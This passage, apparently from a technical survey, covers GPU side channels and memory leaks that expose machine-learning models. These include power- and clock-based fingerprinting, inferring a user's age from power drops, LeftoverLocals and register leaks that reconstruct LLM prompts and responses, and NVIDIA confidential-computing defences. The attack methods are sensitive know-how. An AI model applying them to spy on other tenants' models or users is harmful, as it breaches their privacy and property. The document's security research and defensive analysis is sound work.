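Activity is the amount of switching in each clock cycle. It varies between layers because some keep the arithmetic units busy while others mostly wait for memory, so two models with different mixes of these layers usually draw different amounts of power. Temperature rises and falls with power, but more slowly.

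When its work would exceed a power or temperature limit, a GPU lowers its voltage and clock frequency, a technique called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed that the limit a device reaches first determines which readings leak information. They ran simple arithmetic in a loop on two desktop GPUs. AMD's RX 6600 reached its 100-watt limit, so its clock settled at about 2.5 GHz for addition and 2.16 GHz for integer division. NVIDIA's RTX 3060 held its clock at 1.905 GHz, and its power and temperature varied instead.

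The RX 6600 also ran more slowly when the numbers in the calculation contained more binary 1s, though its power changed only from 97.5 to 98.1 watts.

### What NVIDIA's tools report, and how often

Monitoring programs such as nvidia-smi get their data from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) lists nine readings available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, SM and memory clock speeds, and PCI Express traffic in each direction. Miao and colleagues used the traffic readings to identify language models in another MIG partition.

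Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs to find out what the power reading measures. It needs no administrator rights, but its timing varies between GPUs:

| GPU and type of reading | New value every | Period the value covers |
|---|---|---|
| P100 and V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| Turing GPUs | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" reading | 100 ms | 25 ms |
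| H100, default reading | 100 ms | The previous second |
| Other Ampere and Ada GPUs, default reading on most drivers | 100 ms | The previous second |

A spy that reads the GPU's power more often than the reading updates receives the same value again. Schieffer's team read an H100's power every 20 milliseconds, so they probably received each value about five times.

The clock reading is a momentary sample, not an average. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that an H100's clock moved between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz during one long series of matrix multiplications, so one reading is weak evidence of what work is in progress. NVML also has a counter for total energy used. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), this counter is better for short measurements, because averaging power over a second hides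 brief changes.

To see what a spy could resolve, take a language model with 16 GB of weights and 32 identical blocks, running on an H200. At 4.8 TB per second, reading all the weights takes about 3.3 milliseconds, which is the least time the model needs to generate one token for a single user. If the H200's sensor works like the H100's, the spy gets:

| Part of the model's work | Duration | New power values |
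|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.1 ms | 0.001 |
| One forward pass, producing one token | 3.3 ms | 0.03 |
| A response of 1,000 tokens | 3.3 s | 33 |

Each "instant" value averages the power over seven or eight tokens, and the sensor misses the next 22 or so. The default reading would also produce 33 values, but with so much overlap that they would cover only about three separate seconds. The spy could see roughly how long the response lasted and how much power it used, but could not distinguish individual layers.

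Slow power sensors are also a problem for researchers who study energy use. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that they often make their kernels run far longer than normal to give the sensor time to respond. A spy can't lengthen its victim's kernels, but it can record a busy model for several minutes.

### Energon: recognising transformers from two minutes of readings

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its spy program read power and temperature through nvidia-smi or a Python version of NVML, with ordinary user rights.

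The researchers began with a small translation model on a GTX 1660 Ti, a laptop GPU. The model's encoder, which processes the original sentence, raised power to about 6 watts. Power then climbed in steps to about 20 watts as the decoder produced the translation word by word. The researchers attribute the steps to the growing text the decoder has to process. A convolutional network stayed at about 27.5 watts, with no visible pattern.

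The main tests used an A40, a data-centre GPU. Each model ran continuously for 120 seconds while the spy took seven readings per second, or about 840 per recording. The team recorded every model 100 times, trained a classifier on 80 percent of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

| Models | What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine custom language transformers | Number of attention heads (8, 12, 16 or 32) | 100% |
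| The four custom models with 16 heads | Number of layers | 96.25% |
| Eight public language models | Which of four families | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| Four versions of T5, a Google language model | Number of attention heads | 100% |
| Eight public vision transformers | Which of four families | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best |

The four versions of T5 have 8, 12, 16 and 32 attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, but they also differ greatly in overall size. The classifier could therefore tell them apart by total power and report the matching number of heads, so its perfect score for T5 doesn't show that the spy can count heads in an unfamiliar model.

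The custom models are better evidence, because three of them had 12 layers but different numbers of heads. But the classifier was trained on recordings of all nine, so the experiments show fingerprinting from a short list, though Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the result as extracting the architecture. Four of the eight public language models were versions of T5, so always guessing T5 would identify the right family half the time.

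Letting the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording probably helped as well, because larger models then heated it faster. The researchers argue that a real attacker wouldn't need this step, because a server runs the same model continuously. But a GPU that had been busy for hours would already be warm, so the attacker couldn't observe the same rise in temperature.

The classifier still identified the language-model family with an average accuracy of 89.25 percent when matrix multiplication ran on the same GPU as the victim. Accuracy fell only slightly with three or four programs running at once.

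The attack targets clouds where the spy and victim have separate virtual machines and MIG partitions. Both can read the same physical sensors, which Chaudhuri and colleagues argue MIG can't divide. But their main experiments used an A40, which doesn't support MIG, so they don't show how well the attack works between partitions.

NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and MIG. It said it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose, and it approved publication of the findings. The reply adds an important condition to the advice NVIDIA gave Kim's team.

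### Inferring a user's age from when the power drops

In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested power readings with a victim in a MIG partition of an A100. They already knew which model was running and tried to learn about its user.

The model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, keeps part of a conversation's history in a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates with every token. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer sends a token to only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The history affects this choice, even when the new text contains nothing private. The attack uses this effect as follows:

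1. The service processes the same eight public tokens in 16 sessions at once. One session contains the user's private history, and the other 15 contain copies of a public reference history.
2. The 15 copies all choose the same experts. With 40 layers, eight tokens and six experts per token in each layer, they need 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 expert computations. The user's session adds another wherever it chooses a different expert. In one test it added between 209 and 465.
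3. The service repeats this work many times, so the extra computations keep the GPU busy for about a second longer. The spy detects the end of the work from a drop in power, then compares it with a run in which all 16 sessions contain the reference history.
4. The spy repeats the comparison with four different reference histories. A model trained on other people's histories estimates the user's age from the four delays.

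The spy used the power reading only to detect when the work ended, so it didn't need an accurate wattage. It polled the reading every 20 milliseconds, although an A100 updates it only every 100 milliseconds.

In the first experiment, only the recurrent state came from the private history. The spy's age estimates for 60 people were off by 7.78 years on average, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age. In the second, the service kept each session's complete history, and a single unprivileged account both sent the requests and read the GPU's power use. The average error was 9.64 years, a much smaller improvement over guessing the median.

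The histories came from synthetic authors, so the attack exposed no real user's age. It took 320 seconds of recording per person, plus calibration time, on a GPU with little other activity. The most demanding condition is that the spy must be able to add requests to the victim's session. The researchers' own service allowed this, but an ordinary tenant sharing a cloud GPU would not normally have that access.

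In a separate test on the same A100, an ordinary program in a container with access to only one MIG partition could read the power draw of the whole GPU. This result is relevant to many more attacks and supports Energon's central assumption about MIG. The driver predates Energon, so the test doesn't show whether NVIDIA has since changed its defaults.

### Fingerprinting through clock speed

Some small devices have no power sensor but usually report their processor's clock speed. Malan, Peluso and colleagues used the CPU's clock speed to identify networks on a Raspberry Pi 4 and an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 (*Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services*, 2023). The networks ran on the CPU, not on a GPU.

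Under continuous requests, small and large networks both pushed the clock frequency to its maximum, so the attacker couldn't tell them apart by reading it. The attacker therefore sent requests with pauses of 5, 20, 50 or 100 milliseconds between them, while a program on the device read the frequency every 10 milliseconds.

The pauses work because the operating system adjusts the clock speed according to how busy the CPU is. On the Raspberry Pi, the smallest network took 4.71 milliseconds to process a request and the largest took 119.6. With a 20-millisecond pause between requests, the CPU would be busy 19 percent of the time with the smallest network and 86 percent with the largest. If the system raises the clock speed when the CPU is busy more than 80 percent of the time and lowers it when the CPU is busy less than 20 percent, the largest network would raise the speed and the smallest would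 lower it.

The attack identified 12 convolutional networks with an average accuracy of 98.7 percent on the Raspberry Pi and 92.4 percent on the Jetson, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. The attacker needs an identical device for training, a program on the victim's device and permission to query the network.

*DeepTheft* (2023) suggests that clock readings can reveal a network's layers, rather than only which model on a short list is running. It trained and tested its method on recordings from 11,152 network designs running on a desktop or server CPU. It scored about 99 percent on both of its measures of layer recovery, similar to its results with power readings.

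### How a clock change becomes a delay

A spy may not need to read the clock at all, because a program runs more slowly when the clock slows down:

running time = clock cycles ÷ clock frequency

The spy can learn something about the victim's power use by timing its own code. A loop that needs 2.5 billion cycles takes 1 second at 2.5 GHz. If the victim's work uses so much power that the GPU slows to 2.16 GHz, the same loop takes 1.16 seconds.

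Taneja and colleagues used this effect to read images through a web browser. Their web page made the GPU process a hidden pixel repeatedly until the device reached its power or temperature limit. White pixels contain more binary 1s than black ones, so they slowed the clock and took longer to process. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the clock constant. The attack recovered only about 0.1 bits per second and didn't target neural networks. NVIDIA and the other vendors acknowledged the findings.

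In *Architectural Whispers* (2024), Nazari, Fang and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks, mainly on CPUs. The spy timed six short loops while one of 20 public models ran on another core of the same processor. It identified the family of a known model with up to 96 percent accuracy. A clock with steps of about 100 microseconds was precise enough.

The best result required control of the operating system, because the attacker lowered the processor's power limit to slow it down. An ordinary user has to reach the normal limit by running demanding code on at least two thirds of the idle cores, which an operator would be more likely to notice.

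A similar attack might work between MIG partitions, because Schieffer's seven training jobs together made the whole GPU lower its clock. Nobody appears to have tried to identify a neural network this way. The H100's clock varies during a single task, so a spy would probably have to average many measurements.

### Defences against sensor readings and clock changes

The most direct defence is to let only administrators read the sensors, as NVIDIA now does by default with performance counters. Linux similarly restricted access to a processor power reading after the PLATYPUS attack used it to recover encryption keys, as Fu and colleagues note. They advise cloud operators to treat the power reading of a shared GPU as tenants' private data. Operators could still use it for cooling and maintenance. Restricting access to administrators doesn't stop an attacker who is one.

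Chaudhuri and colleagues propose hiding power and temperature readings from ordinary users while still showing utilisation and memory use. This would stop their own attack but would still expose the kind of memory readings that Patwari and colleagues used on Jetson devices.

Making the readings coarser is a less reliable defense. The A40's default power reading probably already averaged over a second in the Energon tests, and the classifier still worked, because a model that runs for two minutes has a characteristic average power. An operator would also have to restrict the energy counter, because a spy who sees it rise by 24,000 joules in 120 seconds can calculate that the average power was 200 watts.

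Delaying the readings would help even less. Fu's spy compares the ends of two runs, so an equal delay in both cancels out. A fingerprinting spy would still get its answer, but later.

Fixing the clock removes the timing difference but not the power difference. The RTX 3060 held its clock steady in the *Hot Pixels* tests, and its power still depended on the instruction. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found much the same with models that process both images and text. Each model's average power stayed nearly constant across image sizes, whether or not the clock was fixed. Letting the clock vary raised that average by about 5 to 25 percent, depending on the model.

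To prevent both leaks, an operator therefore has to restrict access to the sensors and fix the clock speed so that it doesn't react to the workload. The speed must be low enough that no combination of tenants reaches the power limit. The clock averaged 1,352 MHz for the matrix multiplications on the H100, so fixing it at the lowest observed speed, 1,201 MHz, would reduce performance by about 11 percent.

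## Weights and responses read from memory that was not cleared

Software has partly recovered both the words of a language model's answers and the values of a model's weights by reading data that earlier programs left in the GPU. The attacks described so far, including those that use power readings, can show which model is running or how long an answer is, but none of them recovered the words or the weights.

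A spy that reads leftover data in GPU memory gets the victim's data directly, instead of inferring something about it from a side channel. If a layer outputs 0.73 and the GPU doesn't erase it, the spy reads 0.73 and needs no classifier. Leftover data is also easier to eliminate than contention, which remains as long as programs share hardware. The vendor only has to erase the memory before another program can use it.

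### An old weakness in GPUs

According to *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016), an operating system guarantees that newly allocated main memory reads as zero, but GPUs, which manage their own memory, gave no such guarantee. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) had already shown one consequence on NVIDIA GPUs, involving registers, the small storage locations that hold the numbers a thread is working on. A program that asked for more registers than the GPU could supply received ordinary GPU memory instead, and could find another program's data there. Wang and Oswald list several similar attacks, including one that recovered images from other programs, and say that vendors have since patched many of the weaknesses.

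### LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a newer leak, CVE-2023-4969, in GPU local memory. Local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory, is a small, fast memory inside each compute unit (AMD's equivalent of an SM) where a kernel keeps data it will use repeatedly. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB.

A GPU often finishes one kernel before it starts the next, even if they belong to different programs. On the affected GPUs, nothing erased local memory between kernels, so a kernel that read this memory before writing to it received the previous kernel's values. Trail of Bits, a security company, tested for this by having one program fill local memory with a known number while another looked for it. A program could read values left by another user's program or by a program in another container, and it needed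 no special permissions to do so.

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Its Imagination device didn't leak, but Google found the leak on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected. Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA may have learned of such leaks from earlier research on its GPUs.

### How the spy reconstructed a response

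The victim in the demonstration was a chat session on an RX 7900 XT. It used llama.cpp, a program for running language models, and a public model with seven billion parameters. The model ran as about 33 layers, and the spy could read up to 5.5 MB after each one:

33 × 5.5 MB ≈ 181 MB per query

Nearly half of the leaked data, about 80 MB, was weights. At five bits per weight, the whole model takes up more than 4 GB, so the spy obtained less than 2 percent of it. Trail of Bits assumed that the spy could easily recognise a public model from this much and then download it, but gave no success rate.

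The spy then looked for the input to the model's last layer. This layer multiplies a short list of numbers, called a vector, by a large table of weights to give every possible next token a score:

scores = output weights × input vector

Suppose the vector is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three words, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 3, so the third word is the most likely. In the real model, the weights took up about 128 MB, far too much for local memory, but the vector took up only about 4 KB, so the spy could read all of it. The spy could then calculate the scores with the weights from its downloaded copy.

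Trail of Bits reports that the spy reproduced the response with high fidelity but gives no percentage. The spy missed a token if its kernel didn't run at the right moment, and repeated one if it ran twice before the victim produced another. It sometimes recovered a related word instead of the correct one, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name. Further errors could occur if the server chooses randomly among likely words, because the vector determines each word's score but not which word the server picks.

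The researchers also replaced the victim's kernel for this multiplication with one of their own, because the version of llama.cpp they used kept partial results, rather than the vector, in local memory. They say a more complicated calculation could have achieved the same result without this change, but they didn't demonstrate it.

The attack is a more realistic threat on a shared workstation or laboratory server than in a large cloud. Trail of Bits thought major cloud providers were unlikely to let customers share a GPU, though it couldn't confirm this. On phones, Trail of Bits could usually run the spy only beside the victim's app or immediately after switching away from that app. WebGPU blocked the attack from web pages by clearing local memory before a page could read it.

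### Reading prompts from registers

NVIDIA's GPUs leaked data through a different kind of memory, their registers. Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found in *Whispering Pixels* that GPUs from NVIDIA, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear a kernel's registers before another program used them. The spy reads the victim's data directly, although Pustelnik et al. call this a side channel.

On the Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, the spy could read whatever a kernel had left in its registers. On the NVIDIA RTX 2070, it could read only values that the victim had also written to GPU memory, and only half of the 32 results from each warp. A neural network still exposed a lot of data, because the PyTorch and tinygrad frameworks ran each layer as a separate kernel, which had to write its results to memory for the next one.

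The first attack targeted a small convolutional network that processed images of 28 by 28 pixels, specifically its first layer, whose output still resembles the original image. On the Qualcomm GPU, the spy recovered 256 consecutive values after a single run, which was 44.4 percent of the 576 values one filter produced. On the NVIDIA GPU, the spy got fragments of 16 values and reassembled them by matching their overlapping parts.

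They then attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the NVIDIA GPU. GPT-2 first converts each token into a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector that marks the token's position in the text. It has 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, so the number of possible results is:

50,257 × 1,024 = 51,463,168

The spy can calculate these results in advance because GPT-2's weights are public. If 16 consecutive leaked numbers match part of one result, the spy knows both the token and its position. Pustelnik and colleagues report that this method was 100 percent accurate and missed no tokens, though they don't say how many texts they tested. Decoding took 22.5 seconds per token, or about 38 minutes for a 100-token text, but the spy could do it later on another computer.

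The method should recover generated text as well as the prompt, because a language model takes each new token as input when producing the next one. Pustelnik and colleagues tested only GPT-2, but they argue that the method would work on much larger models because these also convert tokens into vectors. The spy needs a copy of the model to convert the vectors back into words.

Their covert channel, which reads memory directly, carried 240.7 megabits per second on the RTX 2070, more than five times the rate of Han and Talbot's timing channel on the much larger H100.

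This attack is harder to carry out than LeftoverLocals. The spy needs specially written machine code, because the standard compilers the researchers examined did not produce programs that read old register values. The three browsers they checked also set registers to zero before use.

### What vendors have fixed

Trail of Bits reported LeftoverLocals through CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC expected that fixing such leaks would require work from hardware makers, library providers and programmers. The vendors' responses varied:

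| Vendor | Local memory | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Optional protection since May 2024, off by default | The same optional protection |
| Apple | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; an M2 laptop still leaked in January 2024 | Working on a fix in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Firmware patch for some devices by January 2024 | Working on a fix in January 2024 |
| Imagination | Fixed in a driver release of December 2023 | Not tested |
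| NVIDIA | Not affected | Working on a fix in January 2024 |

AMD's bulletins *GPU Memory Leaks* and *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describe the same remedy for the two leaks, a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. An administrator has to turn the mode on, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once.

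AMD's register bulletin, last revised in February 2026, still lists this mode as off by default. An AMD GPU with current drivers can therefore remain exposed, and tenants have to rely on the operator to turn the mode on. AMD lists separate updates against leaks between virtual machines for some data-centre GPUs, including one from May 2024 for the MI300X.

By January 2024, NVIDIA, Apple and Qualcomm had all reproduced the register leak. They promised to fix it, but that doesn't establish which devices have since received a fix. NVIDIA's confidential mode uses signed code to scrub GPU memory, but Pustelnik and colleagues found no sign in NVIDIA's published documents at the time that this mode prevented register leaks.

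The GPU also has to finish clearing the memory before it lets any other kernel start. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after each compute kernel, but it used a second kernel to do so. Trail of Bits warned that a spy's kernel could run between the two and read the data.

Users can protect their own programs by adding instructions that overwrite local memory with zeros at the end of each kernel. This is difficult because most neural networks rely on kernels from optimised libraries. A compiler may also delete the extra instructions, since the program never uses the zeros.

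### The record on trained weights

Nobody appears to have published a software-only side channel that recovers a trained network's weights from a GPU. The attacks that used counters and memory use recovered the network's structure. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models, describes timing attacks as limited to coarse properties such as a model's size or architecture. Timing usually doesn't depend on the values of the weights, and the power readings available to software are far too coarse to reveal them.

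In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from NVIDIA Jetson devices, but they needed electromagnetic probes placed close to the hardware. *Guess My Weight* (2026) used a few hundred power traces to recover a weight stored as a 32-bit number.

Trail of Bits could read 80 MB of leftover data per query, which included weights from a public model. Stealing a secret model's weights this way would be much harder, because an attacker would have to obtain the other 98 percent and work out where each fragment belonged. Repeated queries might not help much if each kernel always leaves the same part of a layer behind. The register attack might also reveal parts of a private model's token vectors, which are trained weights, but the researchers did not try this.

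### Scrambling the layout of a model in memory

An attacker who can copy all of a GPU's memory has a much better chance of recovering the weights. Jain and colleagues copied the memory of an L40S, a data-centre GPU, while it was running a language model, using a modified NVIDIA driver that read the memory over PCI Express. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one input with its correct output. They joined neighbouring memory pages into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the model gave the correct output. They could reconstruct up to 11 GB of a Llama model within about eight hours.

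This software recovers weights, but it reads them directly and needs control of a driver. An ordinary tenant can't replace the host's driver. Jain and colleagues say an attacker could carry out the attack from another host without access to the victim's host, but elsewhere they describe the attacker as having physical access to the GPU, so it is unclear whether another cloud customer could do it.

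CloakLM, their defence, makes copied memory harder to interpret. The vLLM server normally stores each layer in neighbouring 2 MB pages, which CloakLM scatters at random. The model still runs normally because the GPU keeps track of where each page is. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, CloakLM reduced the share of neighbouring addresses stored in neighbouring pages from 91 to 2 percent, without measurably slowing text generation.

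With CloakLM on, the attack could not reconstruct even a 64 MB model in the same time. Such a model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32! (about 2.6 × 10^35) orders, far too many to try. But CloakLM doesn't change the numbers inside each page. If the victim had lightly retrained a public model, an attacker might be able to match each page to the most similar part of the original. The reported test relied on trying page orders, so it doesn't show how well CloakLM would resist such matching.

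CloakLM assumes that the model's host is trustworthy and that the attacker can't run malicious kernels. It also explicitly excludes attacks on leftover memory, so it wouldn't have stopped the spy in LeftoverLocals from reading a response.

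## What NVIDIA's confidential computing mode closes and what it leaves open

CloakLM assumes a trustworthy host. NVIDIA designed its GPU confidential computing mode (GPU-CC) for customers who don't trust the server's owner. GPU-CC encrypts data on its way to the GPU and stops the host from reading it there. It also blocks most of the attacks by neighbouring programs described so far, mainly by giving each customer a whole GPU rather than by encryption.

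### How GPU-CC protects a GPU

GPU-CC works with a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the host's owner. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that the host assigns one or more entire GPUs to a CVM, and only the driver inside that CVM can use them. NVIDIA described the process when it introduced the mode on the H100:

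1. The host turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. The GPU's firmware erases its memory and state, then sets up a firewall before it accepts traffic over PCI Express.
3. The driver in the CVM agrees on encryption keys with the GPU and obtains an attestation report, a signed record of the GPU's identity, firmware and settings.
4. The customer checks the report and allows CUDA programs to run.
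5. When the CVM shuts down, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware erases it again.

The firewall keeps the host out of the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that holds the customer's code and data. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026), a kernel that has used this region can't access memory outside it. Separate copy engines move data in and out, and encrypt whatever leaves. The encrypted data passes through a staging buffer in ordinary host memory, which both the CVM and the GPU can access. On the H100, data in GPU memory is unencrypted, so its secrecy depends on access control.

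The firewall also hides most of the control registers, which hold the GPU's settings and status. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading the whole register range from the host, which took about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 reads returned a nonzero value with GPU-CC off, compared with 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these registers contain, and the researchers want it to explain why the host still needs them.

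### Why customers must check for DevTools mode

A GPU that supports GPU-CC has three settings: Off, On and DevTools. The On setting activates every protection and disables the performance counters. DevTools re-enables the counters so developers can find out why a program runs slowly in confidential mode.

NVIDIA has described DevTools inconsistently. NVIDIA said in its H100 announcement that the setting leaves "security protections disabled". Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption and staging buffers stay on and that only access to the counters changes. Neither description makes clear whether the host could read the counters or only software inside the CVM could.

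The host chooses the setting, so a dishonest host could start the GPU in DevTools mode without telling the customer. In On mode, the driver blocks work until the customer, or the customer's attestation software, marks the GPU as ready. In DevTools mode, the GPU is already marked as ready, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as a known issue in its August release notes. Programs would therefore still run, and a customer who skips the attestation check might never notice the difference.

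The attestation report shows whether a GPU is in DevTools mode. NVIDIA states in the same notes that a GPU in this mode is clearly identified and fails attestation, so the customer should check the report before sending anything secret. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes one way to do this, in which the model arrives encrypted and the CVM receives the key only after it passes the check. The host can't switch to DevTools unnoticed later, because a new setting takes effect only after a reset, which erases the GPU's memory and keys.

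### Differences between Hopper and Blackwell

GPU-CC first appeared on Hopper GPUs, where a CVM normally has one GPU. Customers who need more can use Protected PCIe (PPCIe), a mode that gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches for this mode.

Protected PCIe (PPCIe) mode doesn't encrypt traffic between the GPUs. Hopper would have to pass this traffic through its copy engines to encrypt it, which could slow some programs down, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the mode. NVIDIA decided to trust the links instead. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* on NVIDIA's developer forum confirms that someone with physical access could intercept the data, although the necessary equipment may be hard to get.

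Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink, but the software to use it came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited each CVM to one Blackwell GPU. A customer later reported in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked together over encrypted links. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers now list multi-GPU support for the B200 and B300.

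Blackwell also supports two standards that together could replace the staging buffer by letting the GPU access the CVM's memory directly. TDISP establishes trust between a CVM and a device, and IDE encrypts the PCI Express link between them. The processor, the GPU and any PCI Express switch between them must all support the standards. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reports tests of B200s in which transfers still went through staging buffers.

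| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one CVM | One, or all eight with PPCIe | One, or up to eight |
| NVLink traffic in a multi-GPU CVM | Unencrypted | Encrypted by dedicated hardware |
| Transfers between CVM and GPU | Staging buffer | Staging buffer, or TDISP and IDE where the whole system supports them |

The encryption slows processing only slightly if the software is well configured. In NVIDIA's tests of a language model with 397 billion parameters on B300 GPUs, GPU-CC reduced output per second by 1.0 to 7.5 percent. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured a loss of about 1 to 3 percent on well-configured B200 servers and 30 to 40 percent with poor configurations. For a customer with a small model, having to rent a whole GPU may raise costs more than the encryption does.

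### What NVIDIA promises about side channels

Nertney and Mandakolathur address side channels in two short passages of the white paper. One, headed "Side-Channel Attacks", is about the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to maintain a server remotely. This controller can normally access a GPU's temperature, firmware and performance counters. According to the white paper, GPU-CC blocks any route from the controller to a customer's data and limits its remaining access to "an anonymous card health-only level of detail".

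GPU-CC disables performance counters in On mode because they "could be used to infer the behavior of the device when in use".

Neither passage covers cache contention, delays in host memory or the length of a program's turn on the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur include software attacks among the threats GPU-CC addresses, and exclude denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. A neighbour that times its own code is arguably carrying out a software attack, but they don't specifically promise to stop it. Whether GPU-CC stops a particular attack therefore depends on what the spy and victim still share.

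### Performance counters and free memory

GPU-CC disables the counters in the GPU itself, so even the CVM's administrator can't read them. The driver's default rule, by contrast, still lets administrators read them.

The profiling tools also lose most of their use. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's Nsight Systems still ran, but without CUDA tracing or CUPTI, the interface that Leaky DNN used to read counters. Leaky DNN and the counter-based attacks on Rodinia therefore wouldn't work as published, and InferNet would lose its profile of the victim's kernels.

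GPU-CC doesn't disable free-memory queries, but they don't help a spy in another CVM because it can query only the GPU assigned to it. Exclusive assignment, rather than encryption, closes this channel between tenants.

### Contention and partitions on one GPU

The attacks on the scheduler, the load/store unit, the L2 cache and the TLBs all require the spy and victim to run on the same GPU, so they don't work between two CVMs that each have their own GPU. Customers who rent a whole GPU get the same protection from their neighbours even without GPU-CC.

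GPU-CC adds protection against a host that breaks the arrangement. The driver in the CVM encrypts or signs the work it sends, using keys it shares only with the GPU. The host doesn't have these keys, so it shouldn't be able to run a spy's kernels beside the customer's.

Customers apparently can't combine GPU-CC with MIG, although NVIDIA has recommended each for sensitive work. In an undated forum thread, *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user reports that MIG stopped working once GPU-CC was on, and someone replied that "MIG + CC is not currently supported". Another user later asked whether this had changed on Hopper and Blackwell, but nobody answered.

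In the forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, one user pointed out that NVIDIA's first white paper included a use case with several confidential tenants on one GPU, but the newer one doesn't. Another user thought the hardware might support this with MIG but hadn't tried it.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes cover only whole GPUs. Its *Platform Support* page for the early-access version of its confidential containers states that virtual GPUs are not supported. The newer container release notes mention neither MIG nor virtual GPUs. There is therefore no evidence that either works with GPU-CC today, but NVIDIA may add support later.

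If NVIDIA enables MIG, some leaks between partitions could return. The spy in *Behind Bars*, for example, only timed its own reads, so neither disabled counters nor encryption would stop it.

### Links between GPUs

PPCIe gives one CVM every GPU and switch in the server, so other tenants can't spy over NVLink even though the traffic is unencrypted. If each CVM has only one GPU, NVIDIA doesn't support direct transfers between GPUs. A spy therefore can't repeat the attack by Dutta and colleagues, who stored data on the victim's GPU and watched its cache.

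On Blackwell, whether customers share switches depends on how the operator divides the server. For its confidential containers, NVIDIA requires a customer who wants several GPUs in one confidential VM to take every GPU on the host. But operators can divide a B300 server into smaller partitions that share its switches. Encryption wouldn't stop traffic in one partition from delaying traffic in another, though this risk remains untested.

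NVLink has its own counters, which the *NVBleed* spy used to identify programs. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't say whether GPU-CC disables these too. With PPCIe, the CVM controls the switches, so the host shouldn't be able to read their counters. On a partitioned B300 server, software on the host manages the switches and might still be able to read them.

### Host memory

Song and colleagues' attack is the hardest to rule out between CVMs, because GPUs in one server can still share a memory controller. Encryption doesn't remove the delays this sharing causes, which depend on how much the victim writes and to how many pages. The risk to confidential tenants grew in August 2025, when NVIDIA added support for several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU.

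GPU-CC makes the published attack harder in two ways. First, the attack requires the spy's GPU to read pinned memory directly, which a GPU in confidential mode can't do. The spy's GPU would normally be in this mode too, because NVIDIA supports only servers where all GPUs run in CC mode or all run in PPCIe mode. Second, the victim's data passes through a staging buffer, and such copies produced no signal in Song's tests.

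These obstacles may not be enough. Song and colleagues found that the contention also crosses between CPU and GPU, so a spy might be able to time memory reads from its CPU instead. A confidential victim can also still generate heavy traffic. In one test, Song's team found no leak below 2 GB per second, but Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers of about 10 GB per second on a B200.

TDISP would make the connection faster and simpler by removing the staging buffer, but it could also make the attack easier again. The victim's GPU would write directly to the CVM's memory, possibly across many pages, which might leak more to a neighbour. Nobody appears to have tested the attack between CVMs, with or without TDISP. Separate memory controllers should still reduce the risk.

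### Power, temperature and clock speed

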